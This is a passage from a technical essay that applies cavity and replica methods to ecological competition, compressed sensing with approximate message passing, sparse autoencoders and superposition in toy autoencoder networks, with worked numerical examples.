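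**The new species.** Call it species 0. Before it has had any effect on the others, its growth rate is Σₐ c₀ₐRₐ − θ₀. The rates c₀ₐ are new random numbers, so they are independent of the resource levels, and the sum is Gaussian. The growth rate is therefore g + σ_g z, where z is a standard Gaussian variable and

g = μ⟨R⟩ − θ, σ_g² = σ²⟨R²⟩ + σ_θ².

If this is negative, the species dies out. If it is positive, the species multiplies and starts to deplete its own food. At abundance N₀ it lowers the supply of resource a by c₀ₐN₀. Let χ be the average increase in a resource when its own supply rises by one unit and the whole community has adjusted. Resource a then falls by about χc₀ₐN₀, which costs the new species χc₀ₐ²N₀ of its intake. There are M such losses, and c₀ₐ² averages σ²/M, so together they come to σ²χN₀. (Effects that pass from one resource to another have random signs and cancel.)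 The species stops growing when the loss equals its initial growth rate:

N₀ = max(0, (g + σ_g z) / (σ²χ)).

The abundances therefore follow a Gaussian cut off at zero. The denominator is the reaction term. In a Hopfield network, this feedback corrects the size of the noise, but here only this feedback keeps a successful species from growing without limit.

**The new resource.** Its supply, minus what the existing species would eat before they adjust to it, is also Gaussian. We can write it as k + σ_k z, with

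k = K − (S/M)μ⟨N⟩, σ_k² = σ_K² + (S/M)σ²⟨N²⟩.

At abundance R₀, the new resource gives species j an extra intake of cⱼ₀R₀. The species that like it multiply and eat more of it. If ν is the average increase in a species' abundance per unit of extra intake, the additional consumption is BR₀, with B = (S/M)σ²ν. The resource settles at

R₀ = max(0, (k + σ_k z) / (1 + B)).

The new species and the new resource barely affect each other, because only a single rate c₀₀ connects them. Clark and Sompolinsky's perceptron calculation has the same two-sided form. They point out that this form saves work, because each new component receives feedback only through the opposite side.

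**Closing the equations.** The new species is no different from the others, so its chance of surviving must equal the fraction φ_N of species that survive. Averaging N₀ and N₀² over z must likewise give ⟨N⟩ and ⟨N²⟩. The same three conditions hold for the resources, with a surviving fraction φ_R. Two more equations come from differentiating the formulas for N₀ and R₀, since extra food or extra supply changes the abundance of survivors only:

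ν = φ_N / (σ²χ), χ = φ_R / (1 + B).

Substituting ν into the equation for χ gives

χ = φ_R − (S/M)φ_N = (M* − S*) / M.

The response of the resources is thus the number of surviving resources, M*, minus the number of surviving species, S*, divided by the total number of resources. It must be positive, because otherwise the abundances would be infinite or negative. So fewer species survive than resources, and the calculation reproduces competitive exclusion without counting equations and unknowns.

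One example has 400 species and 100 resources, with μ = σ = 1. Supplies have mean 3.65 and standard deviation 1, and every species requires an intake of 1.43. The solution has φ_N = 0.16 and φ_R = 0.84, so about 63 species survive on 84 resources. The response χ is 0.21 and 1 + B is 4.1, so a resource ends up at about a quarter of the level it would have if its consumers did not multiply. A theory without the reaction term would therefore be badly wrong at this load.

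The predictions work well in small systems. Advani and colleagues simulated communities of 30 species and 30 resources and found nearly exact agreement for Gaussian consumption rates. When each rate was either 0 or 1, the agreement was only qualitative. They attribute the difference to the negative rates that a Gaussian includes, which correspond to species that produce a resource to their own detriment. With 100 species and 100 resources, *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* reports close agreement for rates of 0 or 1 as well. As in the Hopfield calculation, only the ratio of the two large numbers matters, so the method doesn't need more resources than species.

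### How closely species can pack

The number of surviving species per resource follows from the same equations:

S*/M = Bχ = φ_R B / (1 + B).

S*/M can come close to φ_R if the feedback B is strong. This result depends on resources that renew themselves. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2019), in *Effect of Resource Dynamics on Species Packing in Diverse Ecosystems*, studied resources that flow in at a constant rate and wash out, as nutrients do in the gut. They found that S*/M then stays below one half. In their simulations with 500 species and 100 resources, species filled no more than half of the niches.

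Cui and colleagues write that they lack an intuitive explanation for the value of exactly one half, but the algebra shows where it comes from. Let ω be the rate at which a resource washes out or is eaten before the species adjust to it, and let K₀ be its inflow. With feedback, the level R of the resource satisfies

R(ω + BR) = K₀.

If ω falls by one unit, R rises by R/(ω + 2BR), with a 2 because R occurs twice on the left. The number of surviving species per resource is again Bχ, which is now the average of BR/(ω + 2BR). This number is less than one half as long as ω is positive, however strong the feedback.

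The bound changes if species that eat more also need more. If consumption and required intake are loosely linked, S*/M can rise above one half but stays below one. If the link is exact, more species can coexist than there are resources, but Cui and colleagues found that modest departures from an exact link bring back the limit of one half.

### When one stable state gives way to many

The cavity calculation assumes that the community has a single steady state, which shifts only slightly when a species arrives. In the random Lotka-Volterra model, this assumption fails once the interactions vary too much. *Interaction patterns and diversity in assembled ecological communities* (Bunin, 2016) describes three regimes. When the interactions vary little, the community always reaches the same equilibrium. When they vary more, the outcome depends on the order in which species arrive, and there may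 be cycles or several equilibria. In the third regime, the abundances grow without bound and the model is no longer meaningful.

The cavity equations also give the threshold. Suppose that the interactions have mean μ/S and variance σ²/S, that the effects of two species on each other have correlation γ, and that every species would reach an abundance of 1 on its own. Adding one species gives

N = max(0, (1 − μ⟨N⟩ + σ√⟨N²⟩ z) / D), D = 1 − γσ²v,

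where v is the average response of a species to a small improvement in its own conditions. Now disturb every species slightly and at random. Each survivor passes its change on to the others, and in every round the mean squared change is multiplied by σ²φ/D², where φ is the surviving fraction. The disturbance dies away if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above.

At the threshold, D² = σ²φ. The equation for ⟨N²⟩ then holds only if the Gaussian is centred on zero, so exactly half of the species survive. Since v = φ/D, the threshold is

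σ = √2 / (1 + γ).

The threshold value of σ is 1.41 for unrelated interactions (γ = 0) and 0.71 for symmetric ones (γ = 1). In simulations of 100 species with γ = 0, *Numerical implementation of dynamical mean field theory for disordered systems* (2019) shows a single equilibrium at σ = 1 and the phase with multiple attractors at σ = 2, as the formula predicts. The formula matches simulations less well for symmetric interactions, where *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* places the instability near σ = 0.5 for 200 species. The species in those simulations differed slightly in how well they did alone, but this should raise the threshold, so the discrepancy must have another cause.

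In 1972 Robert May applied random-matrix theory to ecosystems and found that a community with random interactions is unstable if the number of species times the variance of an interaction exceeds 1. When γ = 0, this would put the limit at σ = 1 if all species survived. But half of them die out first, so σ can rise to √2 before the remaining community reaches May's limit.

According to *Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model* (2026), the cavity solution beyond the threshold describes only one family of equilibria, which share a particular level of diversity. *Quenched complexity of equilibria for asymmetric Generalized Lotka-Volterra equations* (2023) also distinguishes this case from the one below the threshold, where the solution describes the equilibrium that the community actually reaches.

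MacArthur's model doesn't have this problem, although its interactions are also symmetric. MacArthur showed that the species' abundances descend a bowl-shaped (convex) function, which has only one lowest level. The function is convex because the interactions come from shared consumption, Aᵢⱼ = Σₐ cᵢₐcⱼₐ, and a matrix of such products never has negative eigenvalues, whereas a random symmetric matrix does once its entries vary enough. Overlaps between feature directions form the same kind of matrix as shared consumption, so a random Lotka-Volterra model with a rugged landscape is a misleading picture of interference between features.

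MacArthur's model can still become unstable if the benefit a species gets from a resource doesn't match the amount it removes. Let ρ be the correlation between benefit and removal across all pairs of species and resources. *Phase transition to chaos in complex ecosystems with non-reciprocal species-resource interactions* (2023) finds that the steady state is replaced by chaos when ρ falls below √(S*/M*). With 63 species (S*) on 84 resources (M*), the limit is 0.87, so a tightly packed community is stable only if the mismatch is small.

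Rowland-Chandler, Goyal and Shou (2026), in *Resource supply dynamics control stability and chaos in complex ecosystems*, extended this condition to other kinds of supply:

ρ² > (S*/M) ⟨χₐ²⟩ / ⟨χₐ⟩²,

where χₐ is the response of an individual resource. The condition is strict when a few resources respond strongly and the rest hardly at all. For identical resources with a constant inflow, all responses are equal and the condition becomes ρ² > S*/M. Such communities remained stable over a much wider range in the simulations, and when they did lose stability their abundances diverged without a chaotic phase. In a network, a comparable mismatch could arise if an iterative decoder reads features along different directions from those in which the layer stores them.

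### Species as features

A standard way to decode non-negative features from a layer's state h is to look for the values xᵢ ≥ 0 that minimize

½ Σₐ (hₐ − Σⱼ wⱼₐxⱼ)² + θ Σⱼ xⱼ.

Here hₐ is the value of neuron a, and wⱼₐ is the component of feature direction j along that neuron. The first term penalizes any part of the layer's state not captured by the features, and the second penalizes decodings that use many features. Each quantity has a counterpart in MacArthur's model.

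| Ecosystem | Decoder |
|---|---|
| Species i and its abundance Nᵢ | Feature i and its decoded value xᵢ |
| Resource a and its supply Kₐ | Neuron a and its value hₐ |
| Consumption rate cᵢₐ | Component wᵢₐ of the feature direction |
| Shared consumption Σₐ cᵢₐcⱼₐ | Overlap wᵢ · wⱼ |
| Remaining resource Rₐ | Part of hₐ that is still unexplained |
| Required intake θᵢ | Penalty θ |
| Extinct species | Feature decoded as zero |

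The growth rate fᵢ of a species in an empty habitat corresponds to the projection wᵢ · h minus the penalty. Advani and colleagues found that many species with high fᵢ still die out because other species eat their food. Similarly, a decoder can set a feature to zero despite a large projection if that projection comes entirely from interference.

Mehta, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained optimization as ecological dynamics with applications to random quadratic programming*, make it possible to test how exact the correspondence is. They show that the steady state of MacArthur's model solves a quadratic optimization problem: find the resource levels that minimize

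½ Σₐ (Rₐ − Kₐ)²

subject to Rₐ ≥ 0 and Σₐ cᵢₐRₐ ≤ θᵢ for every species. In other words, the resources stay as close to their supply as they can without letting any species grow. The abundances are the Lagrange multipliers of this problem, which measure how strongly each constraint pushes the resources away from their supply. A species that dies out belongs to a constraint that exerts no push.

We can also write the problem in terms of the abundances. For given abundances the best resource levels are Rₐ = max(0, Kₐ − Σⱼ cⱼₐNⱼ), and the abundances then minimize

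½ Σₐ max(0, Kₐ − Σⱼ cⱼₐNⱼ)² + Σⱼ θⱼNⱼ.

This is the decoder's objective except for the cutoff at zero. A resource can run out but cannot become negative, so the ecosystem's objective does not penalize consumption beyond supply, whereas the decoder's objective penalizes errors in both directions. The two problems are the same if no resource runs out, but otherwise they can have different solutions.

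This matters for the two features that share one neuron, with directions +1 and −1. If only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the neuron's value is −1. The decoder returns x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 − θ, which is correct apart from the penalty. In the ecological version, the supply is −1, so the resource disappears, both species starve and feature 2 is lost. With random directions, about half of all neuron values are negative, so the cutoff would spoil most decoding.

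This difference requires only one change to the cavity derivation. If the remaining resources may be negative, their distribution is an ordinary Gaussian without a cutoff, φ_R equals 1, and the response becomes χ = 1 − S*/M. Everything said about the new species also applies to a new feature, except the limit of one half, because an ecosystem with constant inflow minimizes a different function from the squared error.

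Mehta and colleagues compared the cavity solution with direct numerical optimization for 100 resources and a range of loads, and the two agreed closely even at high loads. With few species per resource, nearly all species survived. As the load increased, the surviving fraction dropped quickly and then levelled off, while the number of survivors kept rising slowly.

### Where the correspondence breaks

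In the ecological calculation, the supplies Kₐ are independent of the consumption rates. A layer's state, however, contains the directions of the active features, so the reading of an active feature includes a term for its own value. The ecological solution lacks this term, so it describes only what a decoder would output if the layer contained pure noise.

A network also learns its feature directions, whereas a species enters an ecosystem with fixed resource preferences. Ecosystems still develop some structure because competition selects which species remain. In the random Lotka-Volterra model, Bunin found that survivors compete less with one another than random pairs from the species pool do. The average interaction between two survivors also depends on the product of their abundances, which resembles Hebb's rule. When Bunin replaced the survivors' interactions with fresh random ones, only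 a fraction of those species persisted.

The cavity method can handle this kind of structure because it emerges from random interactions that were there from the start. Training also moves every feature's direction in response to the others. A new feature with a random direction would then interfere more than the existing features do, which breaks the assumption used to close the equations, that the new component is typical of the existing ones. Applying the method to a trained network would require letting the new feature learn its direction too.

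Under competitive exclusion, no more species can survive than there are resources. In the decoding problem, the whole pool of species corresponds to the features a network represents, and the survivors correspond to the features with nonzero values on a single input. A decoder of this kind therefore generally gives nonzero values to at most m features at a time in a layer of width m. This still allows superposition, because different features can be active on different inputs, so the total number of represented features, n, is not limited by m.

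## Recovering sparse features from a known random compression

Recovering the features in a layer is a case of compressed sensing, the problem of finding a list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Here the list contains the n feature values, k of which are nonzero on a given input, and the measurements are the m neuron values. The feature directions are random, with independent components of mean zero and variance 1/m, and the decoder knows all of them.

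### Four classes of decoder

The width a layer needs depends on the decoder, and Shi and colleagues distinguish four classes of decoder. A linear decoder multiplies the layer's state by a fixed matrix. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, it explains at most a fraction m/n of their variance on average, because m neurons carry only m independent combinations of the n features. With 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, this limit is 10 percent, however sparse the features are.

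Linear decoding looks better under a criterion that requires every reading to stay within a fixed error whenever at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1. The required width then grows nearly as k² but only logarithmically with n. This allows very high loads when k is very small. But for k = 50 and n = 10,000, k² ln n is about 23,000, which is more than one neuron per feature.

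A pointwise nonlinearity, such as a ReLU with a bias, lets the decoder discard weak readings. Shi and colleagues give no general width for this class of decoder because the required width depends on the feature values, but we can estimate one for random directions. If all 50 active features have the value 1, the interference variance is k/m. At a width of 1,700 and a threshold of 0.64, the decoder produces about one false positive and misses about one feature per input. The estimate holds only for active values close to 1.

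For each input, sparse optimization considers all lists of feature values that reproduce the layer's state exactly and selects the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of absolute values. This decoder corresponds to MacArthur's ecosystem in the limit of a very small penalty θ. A width proportional to k log(n/k) is enough for recovery.

An unrestricted decoder can try every possible set of k features. *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2011) explains that only the correct set fits the neuron values if m is at least k + 1. So without noise, 51 neurons are enough for 50 active features, but there are about 10¹³⁵ sets to try.

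### From cavity equations to an algorithm

The cavity method gives a fast way to do sparse optimization. For every pair of a feature i and a neuron a, it introduces two numbers. One is x̂ᵢ→ₐ, the estimate of feature i when neuron a is left out. The other is zₐ→ᵢ, the part of neuron a's value that the other features leave unexplained:

zₐ→ᵢ = hₐ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼₐ x̂ⱼ→ₐ

x̂ᵢ→ₐ = η(Σₛ≠ₐ wᵢₛ zₛ→ᵢ).

Here s runs over the other neurons, and η is a threshold function. For non-negative features, η(u) = max(0, u − θ). The decoder starts with all estimates at zero and applies the two equations in turn.

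With 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons there are 10 million pairs. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, reduced the equations to one number per feature and one per neuron. Let zₐ be the unexplained part of neuron a when no feature is left out, so that zₐ→ᵢ = zₐ + wᵢₐx̂ᵢ→ₐ. The squared components of a direction sum to one, so the total input to feature i from all neurons is approximately

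uᵢ = x̂ᵢ + Σₐ wᵢₐzₐ.

Leaving out neuron a lowers this input by about wᵢₐzₐ, which changes the estimate slightly:

x̂ᵢ→ₐ ≈ x̂ᵢ − η′(uᵢ) wᵢₐzₐ.

Each of these changes is small, of order 1/√m. But when we insert them into the equation for zₐ, each is multiplied by wᵢₐ again. The products contain wᵢₐ², which averages 1/m, so they add up instead of cancelling, as in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. The slope η′ is 1 for features with a nonzero estimate and 0 for the others. The result is approximate message passing:

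new x̂ᵢ = η(uᵢ)

new zₐ = hₐ − Σⱼ wⱼₐx̂ⱼ + b · (old zₐ), with b = (number of nonzero estimates)/m.

The last term is the reaction term. Neuron a's earlier value has already influenced the estimates, so subtracting their contribution from hₐ also subtracts the effect of that value. The reaction term adds this effect back. When the iteration converges, zₐ equals the unexplained part of hₐ divided by 1 − b. The factor 1 − b is the response χ = 1 − S*/M of an ecosystem in which resources may become negative and the surviving species correspond to nonzero features.

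Without the reaction term, the algorithm is ordinary iterative thresholding, which engineers had used for years. It takes almost the same amount of computation but fails at sparsity levels where message passing succeeds. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing: II* (2009) ran 200 reconstructions at each setting and found a substantially worse recovery threshold without the term.

### Tracking the noise

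With the reaction term in place, the input uᵢ behaves like the true value xᵢ plus fresh Gaussian noise at every step. A single number, the noise variance τ², therefore describes the state of the whole decoder. The noise comes from features that the decoder has estimated wrongly, so its next value is

τ²(next) = (n/m) ⟨(η(x + τz) − x)²⟩,

where the average runs over the feature values and a standard Gaussian variable z. Donoho and colleagues call this recursion state evolution. In a Hopfield network, the same assumption of fresh noise predicts a storage threshold several times too high, because nothing there removes the echo.

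Suppose 50 of 10,000 features have the value 1, the rest are 0, and the width is 1,000. All estimates start at zero, so the total squared error is 50 and τ² = 50/1,000 = 0.05. The noise has a standard deviation of τ ≈ 0.224, and we set the threshold at two standard deviations, or 0.447.

The threshold reduces each active feature by 0.447, which contributes 0.20 to its squared error, and the noise contributes another 0.05. The 50 active features have a total squared error of 12.4, slightly less than 50 × 0.25 because the estimates cannot fall below zero. About 2.3 percent of the 9,950 inactive features exceed the threshold. These 226 false positives are mostly small and add 2.9 to the total squared error, bringing it to 15.3, so the new variance is 0.0153.

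| Step | Noise variance τ² | Threshold 2τ | Error of active features | Error of inactive features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.447 | 12.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.0153 | 0.248 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.137 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The threshold shrinks with the noise, so the number of false positives stays at 226 while their values approach zero. From the second step on, each step reduces the variance by a factor of 3.3, and after ten steps it is below one hundred-thousandth of its initial value. The reaction coefficient b is about 0.28 because 276 estimates are nonzero. Counting only the 50 active features would give a much smaller correction.

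If the layer also contains noise that no feature explains, with variance Δ along each direction, this noise enters again at every step. For small Δ, the variance settles at about 1.4Δ. At a width of 400 it settles at about 4.3Δ, because the decoder amplifies noise more strongly near the point where recovery fails.

### How wide the layer must be

State evolution also gives the recovery threshold. Let the decoder's threshold be s standard deviations of the noise. When the noise is weak, an active feature has an expected squared error of (1 + s²)τ², and an inactive one has g(s)τ², with

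g(s) = (1 + s²)Φ(−s) − sφ(s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The noise dies out if the total is less than mτ². Choosing the best s gives the critical width

m = min over s of [k(1 + s²) + (n − k)g(s)].

If features can also be negative, 2g(s) replaces g(s). The formula is a rearrangement of the one Donoho and colleagues derived. They also showed that the condition for weak noise is sufficient at every noise level, so the threshold does not depend on how the nonzero values are distributed.

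With 50 active features among 10,000, the critical width is 307 for non-negative features and 354 for signed ones. At the best s, the critical width also equals the expected number of nonzero estimates, including false positives. The coefficient b is then 1 and the response χ is zero, so recovery fails at the same point where an ecosystem would reach the limit of competitive exclusion.

| Decoder | Width for k = 50, n = 10,000 | Quality of the readings |
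|---|---|---|
| Linear, for every allowed input | About 23,000, up to a constant | Within a fixed error |
| Projection and one threshold | About 1,700 | About two errors per input if active values equal 1 |
| ℓ1, signed features | 354 | Exact on typical inputs |
| ℓ1, non-negative features | 307 | Exact on typical inputs |
| Exhaustive search | 51 | Exact on typical inputs |

Kabashima, Wadayama and Tanaka (2009) derived the ℓ1 threshold with the replica method in *A typical reconstruction limit of compressed sensing based on Lp-norm minimization*. Among the lists that match the measurements, they gave higher probability to those with a smaller norm, then averaged over the random directions and the true list. When half the features are nonzero and signed, their critical ratio m/n is 0.8313, which matches the state evolution formula. They tested this on systems of 10 to 30 features, with a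 million trials at each size, and extrapolating to infinite size gave 0.8317. They also found that typical inputs need far fewer measurements than the worst-case guarantees available at the time required.

The same calculation shows where replica symmetry can be trusted. For the ℓ1 norm, the symmetric solution is stable down to the threshold. If the decoder instead minimizes the number of nonzero features, replica symmetry predicts the ideal limit m = k, but the solution is always unstable. That limit agrees with the counting argument for exhaustive search, although the replica-symmetric calculation is not valid there. Minimizing the sum of squares requires m = n, which allows no compression.

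When few features are active, the best threshold s grows like √(2 ln(n/k)), and the active features account for most of the error. The critical width is then about

m ≈ 2k ln(n/k).

| Features n, with k = 50 | Non-negative | Signed | 2k ln(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 307 | 354 | 530 |
| 1,000,000 | 656 | 713 | 990 |

The approximation is too high in both rows because its corrections shrink very slowly as features become sparser. Donoho and colleagues give the limit as m ≈ 2k ln(n/m), which is equivalent for extremely sparse features but much more accurate here. Solving it for m gives 339 and 723.

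The layer needs only about twice the width for 100 times as many features. For non-negative features, the load at the threshold rises from about 33 to about 1,500. The calculation doesn't need more neurons than features, but it does need enough neurons for each overlap to be weak, and enough active features and false positives for their total error to be predictable.

The single-threshold argument for sparse patterns gives the same formula, but a single threshold only makes false positives rarer than active features. Iteration removes the errors entirely and works for features of any strength.

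### What a known prior adds

The ℓ1 decoder uses only the fact that most features are zero. A decoder that also uses how often features are active and how their values are distributed can replace the threshold function with the expected value of x given the noisy input u. *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2012) derives this decoder by tracking the full probability distribution of each feature. In a large system, the measurements contribute a Gaussian factor to each distribution, so the decoder only has to track a mean and a variance for each feature.

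Replica symmetry is correct when the decoder's prior is right, because the true list of features then has the same statistics as a random draw from the decoder's probability distribution. Two copies of the system are therefore as similar to each other as each is to the truth, which rules out the many levels of similarity found in a spin glass.

If 40 percent of the features are active, with Gaussian values, ℓ1 recovery needs a ratio m/n of about 0.75. Message passing with the prior needs 0.59, and the theoretical limit is 0.40. Between 0.40 and 0.59, the measurements determine the features, but message passing fails to find them. The replica method explains this failure by giving the probability that a list of feature values drawn from the decoder's distribution lies at a given distance from the true list. This probability has its largest peak at distance zero and a second peak farther away.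 The algorithm starts at a large distance, so it reaches the second peak and stays there. Krzakala and colleagues compare this to a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid although the crystal has lower energy.

Measurements can be designed so that recovery starts in one block of features and spreads to the rest, as a crystal grows from a seed. The design measures the first block more thoroughly and links each block to its neighbours. In an example by Mézard (2020), in *Statistical physics and statistical inference*, 50,000 variables form 20 blocks. The first block has as many measurements as variables and the others half as many, which gives 0.525 measurements per variable overall. This is below the barrier of 0.59 for message passing with unstructured directions, yet message passing solves the first block within 10 steps and the first nine within 100. The barrier therefore depends on both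 the algorithm and the lack of structure, and arranging the directions differently can remove it.

These gains matter less for heavy superposition with few active features. Donoho and colleagues show that when n is much larger than m, no other choice of η improves the threshold by more than a vanishing fraction. Message passing on unstructured directions would thus be unable to close most of the gap between 354 neurons and 51.

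Krzakala and colleagues show that, without noise, sampling from the decoder's posterior distribution recovers the features whenever m exceeds k, even if the prior has the wrong density and the wrong distribution of values, as long as it allows the true values. The practical algorithm is more sensitive to a wrong prior. With a Gaussian prior, it hardly improves on ℓ1 when the nonzero features are all +1 or −1. It can learn the features' density, mean and variance from the measurements, but not a distribution shape that the prior excludes.

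### Proofs and assumptions

Mathematicians have confirmed the physicists' predictions most fully in compressed sensing. Donoho and colleagues found that their formula for the ℓ1 threshold agreed to numerical precision with a much more complicated one already proved from the geometry of random polytopes. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, then used a technique from spin-glass theory to prove state evolution for independent Gaussian directions in the limit of large systems. *The Replica-Symmetric Prediction for Compressed Sensing with Gaussian Matrices is Exact* (2016) proved the replica prediction for the best possible decoder with a known prior.

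All three results assume random directions, and this is the hardest assumption to transfer to a trained network. The components need not be Gaussian, since experiments by Donoho and colleagues gave similar thresholds for other random matrices and for randomly chosen rows of a Fourier transform. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of a Typical Reconstruction Limit of Compressed Sensing* (2010) finds the same ℓ1 threshold for every ensemble of directions whose statistics do not change when we rotate the space of feature values. Without this symmetry, the threshold can change. Training breaks the symmetry whenever it gives related features related directions, because rotating the feature values would mix related features with unrelated ones.

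Like the simple interference estimate, the theory also assumes that the overlaps between directions are unrelated to which features occur together. But a network may have learned to reduce the overlap between features that often occur together.

Message passing takes many steps, but a network's next layer reads the state only once. In the worked example, the squared error after one step is still 31 percent of the squared signal. A layer can therefore contain enough information to determine every feature even if the next layer can't read the features accurately. A low error for an iterative decoder is evidence about what the layer stores, but only indirect evidence about what the network uses.

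### When the directions are unknown

We can observe a trained network's neuron values but not its feature directions. Dictionary learning estimates both the directions and the feature values from many samples. Klindt and colleagues argue that networks trained to classify inputs recover the underlying features up to a linear mixing, which sparse coding can undo with guarantees from compressed sensing. Those guarantees apply only when the directions are known, so the number of samples needed to learn the directions is a separate question.

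A count of equations gives a first estimate. P samples supply mP neuron values. The unknowns are the mn components of the directions and about kP nonzero feature values, so we need roughly

P > mn/(m − k).

With 10,000 features, 50 active and a width of 1,000, the count is about 10,500 samples, slightly more than one per feature. It does not include the difficulty of finding which features are active. The order and scale of the features also remain undetermined, because relabelling them, or doubling the length of a feature's direction while halving the feature's values, leaves the neuron values unchanged.

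In 2013, Ayaka Sakata and Yoshiyuki Kabashima used the replica method to study this problem for random directions. They found that the number of samples needs to grow only in proportion to the number of features, as long as m exceeds k. In the same year, Florent Krzakala, Marc Mézard and Lenka Zdeborová found regions where learning is impossible, possible but hard, or easy, much as for known directions. Their calculations also use large m and n at a fixed ratio, so they allow a load above one. But they assume that the features are independent and that the decoder is given the statistics of both the features and the directions.

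In practice, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, small networks that turn the layer's state into a longer list of mostly zero values and then rebuild the state as a weighted sum of learned directions. A sparse autoencoder computes the list in one pass, with a linear map followed by a ReLU or a similar function, so it belongs to the same class as the single threshold even when it has learned the right directions. Using separate directions to read the state helps little if the true directions are random and n is much larger than m, because the best linear map is then close to a rescaled projection onto the true directions.

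Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated a closed-form optimal solution for an autoencoder that has no bias, uses the same directions for reading and rebuilding, and minimizes only the error in the rebuilt state. When the true directions form opposite pairs or polygons, as in small toy models, an optimal autoencoder learns those directions, but its feature values can still be wrong.

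In one of their examples, feature 1 has its own neuron, and features 2 and 3 share another with directions +1 and −1. The true feature values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the neuron values are 0.5 and 0.2. The autoencoder returns feature values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reproduce the neuron values perfectly but reduce feature 2 from 1.0 to 0.2 and lose feature 3. No other decoder could reliably do better, since values of 1.0 and 0.8 for features 2 and 3 produce the same neuron value as 0.2 and 0. The information was already missing from the layer, so the example is stronger evidence against using reconstruction error as a test than against sparse autoencoders.

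The same work proves that recovery becomes exact and the solution unique when features are so sparse that more than one is almost never active at once. The proof assumes that no two directions have a positive overlap. A space of m dimensions holds at most 2m such directions, so the result does not apply to loads above two. About half of all pairs of random directions violate the assumption. To improve recovery when features are less sparse, Cui, Zhang and colleagues give less weight in the loss to neurons that many features share. In their experiments, this change produces clearer features.

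Shi and colleagues review other results, some of which support recovery and some of which cast doubt on it. Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that a modified sparse autoencoder recovers the features of a particular statistical model. Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed a wider family of training objectives and showed that different sets of directions can solve them equally well. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested the usual measures of success by training autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several measures, so a high score on those measures does not show that an autoencoder has found the network's own directions.

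## A trained autoencoder with many interchangeable features

The calculations for memories, ecosystems and sparse recovery all start from random patterns, preferences or directions fixed in advance, but a neural network learns its directions during training. The simplest model that does this is the autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, in this case after compressing n feature values into a layer of width m.

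### Compression and readout

The network computes

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions w₁, …, wₙ. The readout uses the same matrix, transposed, so yᵢ is the ReLU of the projection of the layer's state onto wᵢ plus a bias bᵢ. The features are independent. Each is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of

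Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A negative bias acts as a threshold, and a positive one lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not represent. Without the ReLU, the network would represent the m most important features and discard the rest.

Elhage and colleagues analysed this loss by grouping inputs by the number of active features. If only feature i is active, the readout of feature j has a squared error of ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢxᵢ + bⱼ)². This is zero when the overlap wⱼ · wᵢ is negative and the bias is not positive. In small networks with very sparse features, training therefore favours negative overlaps, and the feature directions form opposite pairs or polygons. When many features are active, each readout receives a sum of many overlaps, so the exact arrangement should matter less.

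Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, gave the first solution for large networks of this kind. They gave all features the same firing probability p and the same importance, making them interchangeable, and let n grow while p and the load n/m stayed fixed. In this proportional limit, the active count E = np grows with n. Their network also learns a separate readout matrix V in place of Wᵀ.

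### Three numbers instead of a matrix

The output depends on the weights only through the n-by-n matrix G = VW:

yᵢ = ReLU(Gᵢᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Gᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ).

In large trained networks, Cowsik and colleagues found that the diagonal entries of G are nearly equal, and so are the biases. The off-diagonal entries look like noise, with nearly the same mean and variance in every row. In a network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01. They describe this as a statistical permutation symmetry, meaning that exchanging two features changes individual entries of G but not the statistics that determine the loss.

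With a for the common diagonal entry and b for the common bias, every readout has the form

y = ReLU(a(x + ν) + b),

where ν is the interference divided by a. Its distribution is approximately Gaussian, so only its mean and variance matter. A change in b can cancel the mean, which leaves the variance σ². The whole network therefore has three order parameters: a, b and σ².

The loss per feature splits into a part for inactive features and a part for active ones:

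L = (1 − p)L_off + pL_on

L_off = ⟨ReLU(aν + b)²⟩

L_on = ⟨(u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²⟩.

Here u is the value of an active feature, and the angle brackets mean an average over u and ν. L_off measures false positives, and L_on measures errors in the values of active features. The interference is a complicated but deterministic function of the input. The readout of feature i receives only the sum xᵢ + νᵢ and cannot separate the two parts, so the interference acts as noise.

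### The least possible interference

Training can set a and b freely, but the width limits how small σ² can be. Suppose we scale G so that its diagonal entries are 1. Because G passes through a layer of width m, its squared entries must then add up to at least n²/m, as in the proof of the Welch bound. Cowsik and colleagues extend the argument to matrices that are not symmetric, which they need because V and W are separate. Subtracting the diagonal and multiplying by the variance of a feature value gives

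σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1).

Equality holds only if G is symmetric and all its nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Any such G can be written as WᵀW, so the separate readout matrix brings no advantage here.

For sparse features and a high load, the smallest variance is about E/(3m), the same as in the simple estimate of interference.

The rank limit holds for every possible matrix, so this step, unlike the cavity method, does not require knowing how training distributes the directions. The theory requires only the symmetry, the Gaussian shape of the interference and the assumption that training gets close to the limit.

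### How the loss falls with width

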